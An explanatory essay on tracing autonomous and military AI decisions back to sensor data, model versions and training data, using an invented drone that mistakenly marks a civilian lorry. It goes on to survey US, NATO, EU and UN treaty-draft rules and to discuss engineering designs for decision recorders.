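# Tracing the decisions of autonomous systems back to sensor data, commands, algorithms and training data

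## What it means to trace a machine's decision

In artificial intelligence, traceability means that people can follow a system's output back to the inputs, commands, software and data that produced it. In ordinary software engineering, the word concerns how a product was built. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) quotes a standard that defines it as the degree to which relationships can be established between things like requirements, system elements and tests. For example, a piece of code can be linked to the requirement it meets and the test that checks it. For software that acts on its own, the word also covers behaviour. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), which examines an AI agent that reads files and operates other programs, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how an action came about, including the inputs, intermediate decisions,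 memory use and calls to outside tools.

Armed forces are especially interested in tracing decisions because a military system that acts wrongly can kill people, and someone has to answer for it afterwards, often when the records are almost the only evidence. Both the US Department of Defense and NATO list traceability among their principles for AI.

### A drone marks a lorry

In an invented case, a commander orders a drone to patrol a strip of farmland, ten kilometres by six, between five and eight in the morning and mark armoured vehicles. An operator turns the order into mission parameters, which limit the area, time, target type and permitted action. Here they are a polygon on a map, a start and end time, the class "armoured vehicle", and one permitted action, "mark", which puts a symbol with coordinates on the operator's screen. At 06:12 the drone marks a civilian lorry with a dark cab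 and a long load under a green tarpaulin.

A decision chain is the sequence that leads from an order and a sensor reading, through software and people, to an action. In this one, the camera delivers a frame, which the computer handles as a table of brightness values. The lorry takes up about thirty pixels by twelve. The frame goes to a detector. Detectors in the widely used YOLO family ("You Only Look Once") pass the whole picture through a single neural network and return boxes with class probabilities. The detector returns a box around the lorry with 0.64 for "armoured vehicle" and 0.31 for "lorry". A planner, which is ordinary code, then applies a rule to circle once and mark the object if its class is on the target list, the score exceeds 0.60, the position lies inside the polygon and the time is within the window. All the conditions hold, so the symbol appears.

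Such errors occur. An experimental image classifier in *Quantum-Tunnelling Oscillators for Cognitive Modelling and Neural Computation* (2026) tended to label civilian trucks as military when they had darker cabins or towed long green loads, though the dataset was too small for firm conclusions. A closer parallel appears in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence-electronics company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It describes a test of a ship classifier on a deliberately chosen photograph of a whaling ship. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which the paper counts as a civilian class, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military one. Based on a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the result, the paper concludes that the whaler's harpoon raised the military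 score.

Small objects are hard to detect from the air in any case. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of detectors on new recordings of soldiers and vehicles. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage of this kind. On objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels filmed from above, no model scored over 10% on a strict measure of average precision, which rewards finding objects and boxing them tightly and penalises false alarms. The lorry in the example is in that size class.

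### Written rules and trained weights

An investigator who wants to know why the planner marked the lorry can open the planner's code, find the line containing 0.60, and ask the programmer why the value is not 0.70. The detector has no such line because it is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

Training works roughly as follows. The network is a long formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. It multiplies pixel values by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple bend or cut-off, and repeats this layer after layer until it arrives at one probability per class. At first the probabilities are poor. For each training picture a person has supplied the right label, and the training program computes a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that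 the network gave to that label. A probability of 0.1 costs 2.30, and a probability of 0.9 costs only 0.11. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the penalty, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty with respect to that weight)

The process then repeats with the next pictures. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network this way to tell ten military vehicles apart in radar images, starting from weights already trained on ordinary photographs. With 3,671 images, batches of 128 and thirty passes through the data, training takes fewer than 900 rounds of adjustment, each changing tens of millions of weights. The result is a file of numbers, and the pictures are no longer needed. A model version is one exact set of these numbers,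 together with the code and settings for running it.

This is why no line of code corresponds to "this is a tank". The code has instructions to multiply, add and cut off values, and they would be much the same for any other subject. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, for example, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used a recent YOLO model to distinguish 93 breeds of dog. If the word "tank" appears in a detector's files at all, it is as a label for one of the outputs, such as number seven. Anyone with the file can read every weight and recompute the 0.64, but they would still not find a rule for recognising a tank.

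A learned component's behaviour reflects its training data, sometimes in unexpected details. Liezenga and colleagues noticed that a detector's box around an armoured vehicle could leave out the gun barrel, which human annotators had included. This did not surprise them, because the civilian drone footage they had used for further training contains no tanks.

The difference also changes what testing can establish. Alblas and colleagues note that engineers can go through the possible failures of a rule-based system one by one, because its behaviour is explicitly defined. A learned component has implicit boundaries between its classes and a practically unlimited range of possible input images, so engineers mostly judge it on a finite set of samples, which can be misleading. Alblas and colleagues applied one classifier, with the same weights throughout, to vehicles in three videos from Ukraine.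 It was right 81% of the time on the first, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. They attribute the variation to video quality.

### A link is not yet a reason

Traceability, explainability and transparency should be kept distinct in the debate on military AI. A process is traceable, in the narrow sense, if one can correlate certain outputs with inputs. It is explainable if one can also state that correlation in words, as a reason a person understands. It is transparent, in the strict sense, if the organisation running it makes information about it public. An army could publish the drone's entire source code and still be unable to say which part of the frame led to the mark. It could also trace the mark completely and keep the result classified, which is why strict transparency is an awkward requirement for armed forces.

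Traceability is necessary for explainability but not sufficient. Shaya's radar experiment shows how wide the gap can be. On whole images from MSTAR, a public collection that researchers have used as a benchmark for over 25 years, the network identified the vehicle correctly 99.1% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the central square of every image, including the vehicle, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a network on what was left. It still identified the correct vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ground around each vehicle has a signature that appears in both the training and test images.

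The output of that network does depend on its input, and anyone can repeat the run and get nearly the same figure, but the reason has nothing to do with vehicles. A network trained on bare ground can only use the ground, but networks trained on whole images also seem to rely on the background. In earlier work that Shaya cites, removing the background from the images given to an already trained classifier cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, nearly as low as when the vehicle itself was masked (27%). Shaya's results on a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle types also suggest that networks use the background. On unfamiliar scenes, networks given whole images reached 22.8% accuracy and networks given only the vehicle reached 30.8%, so including the background made the results worse.

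Even a perfect trace from frame to mark therefore doesn't explain why the lorry got the score it did. The green load may have raised the score, or the muddy track may have, if the armoured vehicles in the training pictures were mostly on muddy tracks.

*Outlining Traceability* (2021), by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll, goes beyond the narrow definition. In it, traceability requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll values records of how a system was built and run because they connect to the aims of governance, and values transparency when and because it helps to hold someone accountable. On this view, an inquiry into the lorry should examine the frame and the weights, but also who collected the training pictures, what the detector was meant for, and who judged it good enough for farmland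 at dawn. Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB also use the term traceability broadly, to include monitoring, auditing and the question of who is responsible for an erroneous decision.

*The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) supports the broad sense, arguing that no system is wholly inscrutable because somebody always decided that it was fit for some use and must have had grounds for thinking so. Explanations of mechanism, by contrast, risk becoming "just-so" stories that lend credit to a wrong account. Against this, Computer Weekly quotes the International AI Safety Report of 2026 as finding that the behaviour of general-purpose models is often difficult to predict "even for developers". Kroll's answer is that fielding inadequate technology is malpractice by whoever controls it. That seems right about responsibility, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know why this lorry scored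 0.64 on this morning. A good file on the detector's purpose and testing will not explain that score either. The narrow sense at least lets one check whether a given link exists.

### Four questions for an inquiry

Suppose an inquiry opens the next day. It has to find out four separate things, and finding out one can easily be mistaken for finding out another.

To establish what happened, the inquiry needs records of the frame, the box, the scores, the rule that fired, the operator's clicks and the time of each. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) states that tracing back to a cause works only if no information about origins is lost along the way. If the drone discarded the frame after the detector ran, no later analysis can recover it.

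Replaying the decision means running the recorded frame through the recorded model version to see whether it gives 0.64 again. The source code is not enough for this because, according to Azarang, a modern AI system's behaviour can also change with the model version, instructions, tools, settings and environment while the code stays the same. Azarang surveyed 47 commercial and open platforms for delivering software and AI models and found none whose default records include a fingerprint computed from that whole combination. A successful replay shows that the inquiry has the right inputs and configuration, but it doesn't explain why they give 0.64. *From Observability to Significance* uses the image of a river that one can trace to its source but cannot make run backwards, and in the same way, investigators can sometimes trace a decision without being able to replay it.

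Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, distinguish general causal claims from claims about one event. The general claim that texting at the wheel causes accidents is true with some probability, but whether Alice's texting caused this crash should have a definite answer. For the lorry, the test is to change one thing and ask whether the mark would still have appeared. It might not have appeared if the tarpaulin had been blue, and it certainly would not have with a threshold of 0.70. It probably would not have appeared if the training data had included five hundred lorries under green tarpaulins, but only retraining the detector could confirm that. All three may be causes, and they trace back to different people. Causes are harder to find when a system mixes learned and written parts. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*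 (2023), engineers working on cars' camera and sensor software said it is difficult to find the module at fault. One of them added that a module may work properly and produce strange behaviour only in combination with another.

Pixel data cannot show who authorised the decision. The political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Kacianka and Pretschner set out, describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A drone cannot be that actor. The candidates are the commander who gave the order, the operator who set the parameters, and whoever approved the model version for use. Their authority is also limited. Suppose the commander approved the patrol based on tests of version 12 of the detector, and a technician loaded version 13 overnight. Investigators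 may have a complete log, an exact replay and a known cause, but nobody with the power to authorise the detector that marked the lorry had done so.

### Software that advises and software that attacks

The drone described here is part of a decision-support system, in which the software makes a recommendation and a person decides what to do about the symbol on the screen. An autonomous weapon is a system that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The technical difference between the two can be small. If the drone were armed and its permitted action changed from "mark" to "attack", the same frame, weights and score of 0.64 would lead to a strike. Some systems fall in between, with a person who must approve each attack or who can only watch and call it off.

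Decision support and autonomous weapons are hard to trace for different reasons. With decision support, part of the chain is a person's judgement, and software can record only its outward signs. In a scenario from Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB, a submarine officer has to click a button to acknowledge a warning that the classifier cannot tell a civilian vessel from a military one, and the software logs the click. The log shows that the warning appeared and that the officer responded. It is harder to tell whether the officer considered the warning, though a click half a second after it appeared would suggest not. With an autonomous weapon, there is no human action to examine between detection and attack. The human decisions came earlier, when someone set the parameters and activated the system, perhaps hours before the lorry turned onto the road.

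## What governments and treaty drafts ask for

The main public rules on military AI would require almost no one to keep the records needed for the inquiry into the lorry. The principles of the US Department of Defense and NATO concern how well people understand a system and how well its makers document it. European Union law requires automatic logs but exempts armed forces. In UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2026, states argued over whether such weapons must be "traceable". The clearest proposal to require logs came from a university.

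### Who has to understand the system

The Pentagon took the word "traceable" from the *AI Principles* that the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee, recommended to the Secretary of Defense in October 2019. The board said the department's AI engineering should be advanced enough that "technical experts" have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its methods of operation, including auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. The Department of Defense adopted the principle with some changes in February 2020, as set out in its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The adopted version requires "relevant personnel", rather than technical experts, to understand the system.

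A few engineers who understood the detector might be enough to satisfy the board's wording. Relevant personnel, in the department's version, can also include the operator who sees the symbol, the commander who orders the patrol and the lawyer who advises them. Including them is probably more useful, since they act on the output. But the department decides who is relevant, and a short course could be enough to give an operator an "appropriate" understanding. The department also applied the requirement to the AI capabilities it develops and deploys, rather than to the state of an engineering discipline as the board had, so an auditor can check whether a particular drone meets it.

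In a neighbouring principle, the board wanted people to remain responsible for the development, deployment, use "and outcomes" of AI systems. The department's version leaves out outcomes. This could matter for the lorry, because the wrong mark is an outcome of a patrol that the commander may have ordered properly.

Neither version requires a record of any single decision. An auditor applying the 2020 text to the drone would expect a file on the detector that covers its design, the methods behind it and the sources of its training pictures. Such a file helps with traceability in Kroll's broad sense, but the army could still delete the frame from 06:12 the same evening without breaching the principle.

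The department's website now keeps the 2020 announcement in a historical collection, with a notice that some of the material may be outdated. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, is more specific about weapons. Its January 2023 version requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator. Testers must check the system again after a change. If the drone were an American weapon, a technician who loaded version 13 of the detector overnight without new tests would probably have broken this rule. However, these duties mainly produce test reports, which do not show what a weapon's camera recorded on a given morning.

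NATO governments adopted a joint principle of "explainability and traceability" in the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021 and kept it when they revised the strategy in 2024. The sentence under that heading commits them to AI applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and to verification and validation by NATO or the member states. Although the heading mentions traceability, the sentence does not cover tracing an output back to its inputs. It also does not specify who should be able to understand the applications, a question the American text addresses.

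### The European logging rule

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is much closer to what an investigator needs. It covers high-risk systems, including some used in policing, hiring and border control. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Other articles generally require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

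The Act does not specify exactly what most systems must log. It sets a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for a face in a crowd. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database the software searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If a similar list applied to the drone, the inquiry would have the flight times, the frame with the lorry and the operator's name. It would not necessarily have the score or the model version. It would also lack the frames in which the detector found nothing, so investigators could not use the log to study a tank the drone had missed.

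The Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so none of this applies to armies. If a company sold the same detector to a border agency and a defence ministry, the logging duty could apply only to the border agency's system. The civilian duty does not apply yet either, because the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system.

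### What the UN draft of December 2025 contained

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary devices. Its Group of Governmental Experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text. Since late 2024 it has worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. The draft was meant to supply elements of an instrument on these weapons, whether or not that instrument became a binding treaty.

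The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) applies to systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. It therefore excludes the drone that marked the lorry, along with all other decision-support systems. It covers the armed variant despite the operator's polygon and target list, because setting a target's parameters does not take a system out of the definition.

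Several of the draft's provisions would be hard to satisfy without traceability, logs or records, though it mentions none of these. Under the draft, states should operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Showing afterwards that a weapon stayed within these limits requires a record of the limits, the weapon's position and the times it fired.

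The same is true of the clause on mission parameters. Under it, states should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify these parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning in real time. If the armed drone lowered its own threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 because an operator had confirmed its last twenty marks, only a record of the threshold at the start and at the moment of attack would reveal the change. It is also unclear whether the clause would cover this change. The draft does not define mission parameters, and a threshold is arguably a software setting. The draft also does not explain which changes are significant. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that the word "significantly" worried some observers at an online meeting with the chair in January.

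It can also be unclear which updates need a review. States should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, but file size doesn't show whether version 13 of a detector differs significantly from version 12. After "substantial" replaced "significant", New Zealand's delegate pointed out that a state may need to review a modification to learn whether it requires a review.

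The draft is firmer on investigation, where it uses "must". States must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war, and to act on them. This provision has the most obvious need for records, but it doesn't require states to create any. Rules for data recorders in automated cars, by contrast, list the events to be stored. The provision also covers only incidents that may involve violations. If an armed drone locked on to a lorry and a supervisor called off the attack at the last second, there might be no violation to investigate, although engineers could learn a good deal from the sensor data.

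### The dispute over one clause

According to Acheson, some participants at the January meeting pointed out that the draft was missing previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, and asked for it to be restored. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots made the same request on 4 March. Its *Box IV* (2026) argues that users cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and suggests two places in the text where these concepts could go.

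The chair circulated a new rolling text on 5 June and a draft final report on 7 July, according to the document list of UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The July draft contained all four concepts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, welcomed this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In its view, the clause and the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit together put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate attacks.

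The clause, as delegates quoted it in September, required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be predictable and reliable, and its functioning and effects to be predictable, explainable and traceable. In August the chair had suggested removing the qualifier "adequately" and extending the clause from the weapon's functioning to its effects. Both changes made the clause stricter, but it still did not specify any data. A government could therefore call a detector traceable because it stores every frame and score, or because its weights can be printed out.

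States debated the clause on 2 September in Geneva. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives the speeches in an automatic transcript, which is not an official record and contains obvious slips. The positions were roughly these:

| Position on the clause | Delegations |
|---|---|
| Keep the four concepts | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Spain, Peru, Panama, Armenia, ICRC |
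| Keep them, with a qualifier such as "adequately" | France, Australia, Singapore, Japan |
| Keep the substance in a separate, softer paragraph | South Korea |
| Keep explainability and preferably drop "traceable" | United Kingdom |
| Work with predictability and reliability only | India, Israel |
| No absolute requirement while the terms lack agreed definitions | Russia, United Arab Emirates |
| Replace the clause with testing for reliability | United States |

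Pakistan gave the fullest defence of requiring weapons to be predictable, consistent, traceable and explainable. Its delegate argued that a commander must judge before an attack whether its effects will be lawful, and can do so only if the weapon behaves predictably and consistently. Other paragraphs of the draft require individual accountability and effective investigation. The delegate argued that neither is possible after the event unless traceability and explainability are built into the weapon.

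The critics' main complaint was that it was unclear what the terms would require. Russia was willing to define them but would not accept them undefined. India said that "explainable" and "traceable" are not terms of the law of war and that designers would not know what to build. The United States denied that the law contains any abstract duty to understand a weapon. The critics have a point about definitions, as the example of the printed weights shows, but it is a reason to write a more precise clause rather than to reject the aim.

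Ireland and the ICRC answered the complaint that such requirements go beyond existing law by pointing to the convention's own protocol on mines, which restates general rules and then adds technical ones. Ireland's delegate mentioned the protocol's engineering parameters. Its technical annex requires anti-personnel mines to give a metal detector a signal equivalent to at least eight grams of iron. A treaty could set a similarly specific requirement that a weapon store the frame on which it acted.

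Turkey wanted "should" instead of "must" in the draft's paragraph on individual accountability. It regards the law as unsettled on which individual answers for an attack in which a system identified and selected the target by itself, and on what factual basis. The chair replied that the draft includes terms such as traceability for this reason. A log can supply the factual basis by showing who activated the weapon, with which parameters and which model version. But more data will not settle whom the law holds responsible, because that is a question about authority.

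The United Kingdom gave the most exact definition of the disputed word, "traceable". In the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate says the word generally means being able to track and reconstruct the life cycle, data lineage and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, rather than tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The delegate concluded that the term is so close to explainability that the text would be clearer without it. This conclusion does not follow from the definition, because reconstructing data lineage requires provenance records, and an explanation of how a detector works does not create them. If the clause required only explainability, an army could give a plausible account of why the detector produced its output and have no sensor frame to check it against.

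Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested a way around the dispute over terms. Its delegate found that other paragraphs of the draft already reflected predictability, reliability and explainability, but that traceability was the least represented of the four. The delegate proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should retain "records such as operational logs" sufficient to recount and review how the weapon functioned. This has a clear advantage over the disputed clause because it names records that a state either has or doesn't have. It would still leave much open, including how long to keep the logs and whether they must contain sensor data.

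Despite its reservations about the word, India also proposed a duty of tracing and record-keeping to stop weapons from reaching terrorists and other armed groups. Such records track the physical weapon from factory to depot, much as serial numbers are used to track rifles, so they would show who owned the drone but not why it marked the lorry.

### From the September report to the Review Conference

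On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, he said he had added an explanation of what the disputed concepts require in this context. He had also softened the surrounding paragraph so that states had to ensure only that the weapon "can be understood", rather than that people understand it, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. He had limited the paragraph on investigations to what he considered essential, so as not to interfere in states' internal affairs.

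Traceability seems to have fared better than explainability in this revision. According to the United Nations transcript, Peru that afternoon welcomed the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, while Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same status. If traceability did fare better, the chair had done the opposite of what the United Kingdom proposed the day before.

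The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. When the chair presented it to the preparatory meeting for the treaty's Review Conference, he mentioned human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, accountability, and the requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He did not mention traceability or records, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The final report may therefore differ from the wording of 3 September.

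The Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The legal news site Jurist reported that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Before the last round of talks, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. This was not enough for a mandate, because the parties decide by consensus. No state has a new duty to log what its autonomous weapons do.

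### Accuracy, secrecy and trust

The objections in Geneva were mostly about drafting and law. There are also substantive arguments against making explainability and traceability absolute requirements for military AI. It matters whether these are arguments against keeping records or only against demanding explanations.

One objection is that a law allowing only models that a person can fully explain could make weapons less accurate. The models that recognise objects best are often large neural networks, whose workings people cannot follow. An army might have to use a simpler detector that mistakes more lorries for tanks, and more civilians would be harmed. France made a milder version of this point on 2 September, when its delegate said that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons with machine learning.

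This argument has some force against explanation, but less than it first appears, because it assumes that the army knows how accurate the model is. Shaya's radar experiment shows that a near-perfect benchmark score can depend heavily on the ground around the vehicles. An army that looked only at the score could choose the "more accurate" model and find that it does worse than the alternative in a new landscape. Judging a model's accuracy therefore partly depends on understanding why it produces its outputs. The argument has almost no force against recording, because storing the frame, the box and the score does not change the weights, and the detector returns 0.64 either way. Recording needs storage, power and transmission capacity, which a small drone may lack, but these are engineering limits.

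Secrecy is a more serious worry, because a system whose workings are open to everyone is traceable but also easy to deceive. An enemy that knew the drone's parameters could predict what the drone would do. It might discover that a blue tarpaulin lowers the score for "armoured vehicle" and cover its tanks with blue tarpaulins.

Secrecy is a reason not to publish records, but an army can still show a classified record to an investigator with a security clearance. Secrecy does justify caution about where records are stored, because whoever shoots down a drone could recover a week of frames and patrol areas from its memory. It also limits what a record can achieve. The draft of December 2025 requires only internal mechanisms of investigation, and Pakistan, which supports traceability, stressed the word "internal" to reassure the others. If only the army holds and examines the log, it may satisfy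 the army's own lawyers without persuading anyone in the village where the lorry came from.

The December draft encourages states to exchange their practices in legal reviews but allows for commercial restrictions on proprietary information. If a supplier treats its training data as a trade secret, even the army may be unable to trace the detector's behaviour back to the pictures. The Pentagon's principle of auditable data sources seems to rule this out on paper, but in practice the army would have to secure access to the data in the contract, before it buys.

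According to the argument from trust, people already rely on much that they cannot explain. A commander trusts an experienced scout without knowing what happens in the scout's brain, and doctors prescribed some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked. This trust rests on training, tests and a good record. If an autonomous system had a better record than soldiers at sparing civilians, it would seem perverse to reject it because nobody can explain its reasons.

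This is a fairly persuasive argument against absolute explainability, but it depends on recording. To show that a detector has a good track record, someone has to have stored what it reported, under what conditions, and what the object turned out to be, because any system looks reliable if its mistakes go unrecorded. The comparison with the scout is also weaker after something has gone wrong. The inquiry can ask the scout what he saw, test his answer against other evidence, and recommend a punishment, but with the drone it has only the data that somebody arranged to keep. A track record also belongs to a particular model version, so the good results of version 12 are a reason to trust the drone only if someone can show that it was running version 12.

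## Engineering designs for recording and replaying a decision

In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) expected future weapons to act so fast that people could analyse most lethal decisions only afterwards. They concluded that designers must make these weapons record how inputs led to actions. Engineers then have to work out what the record should contain, how to protect it, and whether anyone can rerun the decision from it.

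### A complete record of one mark

The record below would let an inquiry reconstruct how the drone came to mark the lorry. The values are invented, like the drone.

| Field | Entry for the lorry | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Shutter opened at 06:12:07.433, clock error under a millisecond | Puts frames, positions and clicks in order |
| Raw sensor data | Frame 129,823 as the camera delivered it, with the drone's position, altitude and camera angle | Nobody can recover a discarded frame later |
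| Preprocessing | Scaled to 1280 by 720 pixels, brightness values divided by 255 | The detector received this smaller picture |
| Model version | Fingerprints of the weights file and the detector software, type of processor | Shows whether version 12 or 13 ran |
| Settings | Threshold 0.60, target list, polygon, time window, number format | The same weights can lead to a different action under other settings |
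| Random seeds | None for the detector, 4471 for the route planner | Lets a rerun draw the same random numbers |
| Intermediate outputs | Every box with its scores, the tracker's memory, the rule that fired | Helps to find the step that went wrong |
| Operator commands | The order, the parameters and each click, with the time and the person logged in | Connects the action to people |
| Action | "Mark" sent at 06:12:07.512, symbol on screen at 06:12:08.100 | A command and its execution can differ |

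Recorded times are only useful if the clocks agree. A drone's camera, its navigation unit and the operator's tablet each have their own clock. If the camera's clock is one second off and the drone is flying at 25 metres a second, the log will place a lorry about 25 metres from where it was. An inquiry also couldn't tell whether the operator clicked half a second before or after a warning.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. Scaling the frame down shrinks the lorry from 30 by 12 pixels to 20 by 8, so an investigator looking at the original image sees more detail than the detector received.

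A hash is better evidence of the model version than a file name such as "detector 12", which a technician can change. It is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits for a file of any size, and changing a single weight produces a completely different value.

A full set of intermediate outputs would include the result of every layer of the network for every frame, which could take up more space than the video. If replay works, investigators can recompute these outputs. The drone then only needs to store a few checkpoints, such as the boxes and scores, so that investigators can check that the rerun matches the original. It should also store any data its software carries over from earlier frames. Otherwise, investigators may have to start at take-off to replay the frame from 06:12.

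### Flight recorders for robots

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 parameters. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, the "ethical black box". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that the device would let an investigator discover exactly why a robot decided wrongly, because it would record the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning. That is plausible if the reasoning consists of written rules, but much less so for a learned detector.

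*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for data recorders in social robots. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each entry has the recorder's time and the robot's time, in case the two clocks differ. The standard includes fields for the software's motor commands and what the motor did, for typed or spoken commands, and for a numbered decision with a reason, such as "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest.

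This draft would not have been enough for the lorry. Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional. The suggested default is one camera picture every ten seconds, stored as a compressed JPG. At the drone's frame rate, that would be one frame in 300. The format has a field for the robot's version number but none for a hash of its model, although a manufacturer could put the hash in a free field. These choices are reasonable for a slow household robot with little memory.

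The draft's designers also staged accidents to test whether the logs help investigators. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024, in which volunteers in Bristol acted out a day in a warehouse. "Paul", who wears a powered frame that helps his arms lift boxes, gets into a scuffle with "Mike", who falls and hurts his back. Later, while Paul is working alone, a box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen the performance interviewed the actors and read the log, which recorded twelve values every second.

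The investigators explained the second accident, Paul's fall, with high confidence. Every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment because the frame had lost power, as the organisers had planned. They could not be confident about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movements at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed Mike, but an unplanned fault had kept the muscle sensor data out of the log. A shove can also take less than a second and fall between two readings. This was a single exercise with a fairly simple machine, so it is little guide to how investigators would cope with the log of a neural network. It does show that the very data investigators need can be missing, even when the engineers are present.

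### Two terabytes before breakfast

The drone's camera produces far more data than the exoskeleton. An uncompressed colour picture needs one byte each for red, green and blue at every pixel:

1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 bytes per frame

At 30 frames a second, this comes to about 187 megabytes a second, or 672 gigabytes an hour. A single camera records two terabytes during the patrol from five to eight. Sending the video live would take a radio link of 1.5 gigabits a second.

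A recorder can save space by storing camera images before software fills in their missing colours. Most colour cameras measure only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from the neighbouring pixels. Storing only the original measurements, at one byte each, takes 224 gigabytes an hour and loses no information, as long as the record also identifies the software that filled in the colours.

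Ordinary video compression saves much more space. At eight megabits a second, an hour of video takes only 3.6 gigabytes. But it discards fine detail that human viewers hardly notice, and a lorry twenty pixels long is almost all fine detail. If the detector works on the original frame while the drone stores a compressed copy, replaying the copy might give a score of 0.58, which is below the threshold. The inquiry would not know whether compression, a wrong model version or tampering had caused the difference.

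Engineers can avoid this by storing the detector's input without loss, at least around each detection. Alternatively, the drone can compress each frame, decompress it and run the detector on the result, so that the stored frame matches what the detector received. This adds a little processing time and may reduce accuracy, and the investigators' software has to decompress the frame into exactly the same pixels.

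### Deciding which seconds to keep

Another way to save space is to record continuously into a small memory and keep the contents only when an event triggers it, as cars have long done. A car's event data recorder may hold as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). The UN rules on these recorders, as published on EUR-Lex, exclude the location, the driver, and the date and time of the event from the recorded data. Engineers can use such a recorder to study how crashes injure people, but they could not have used it to find out which lorry the drone marked, or when.

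Automated driving needs more, because the driving system may be the only source of evidence about a collision, as SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) notes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering, therefore requires separate data storage for automated driving. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes this type of storage as logging when the system was in control, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Its main purpose is to monitor safety and establish who or what was driving, though others may use the data to settle liability, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle rules. From a list of events like this, the inquiry could learn that the drone was flying itself at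 06:12, but not why it marked the lorry.

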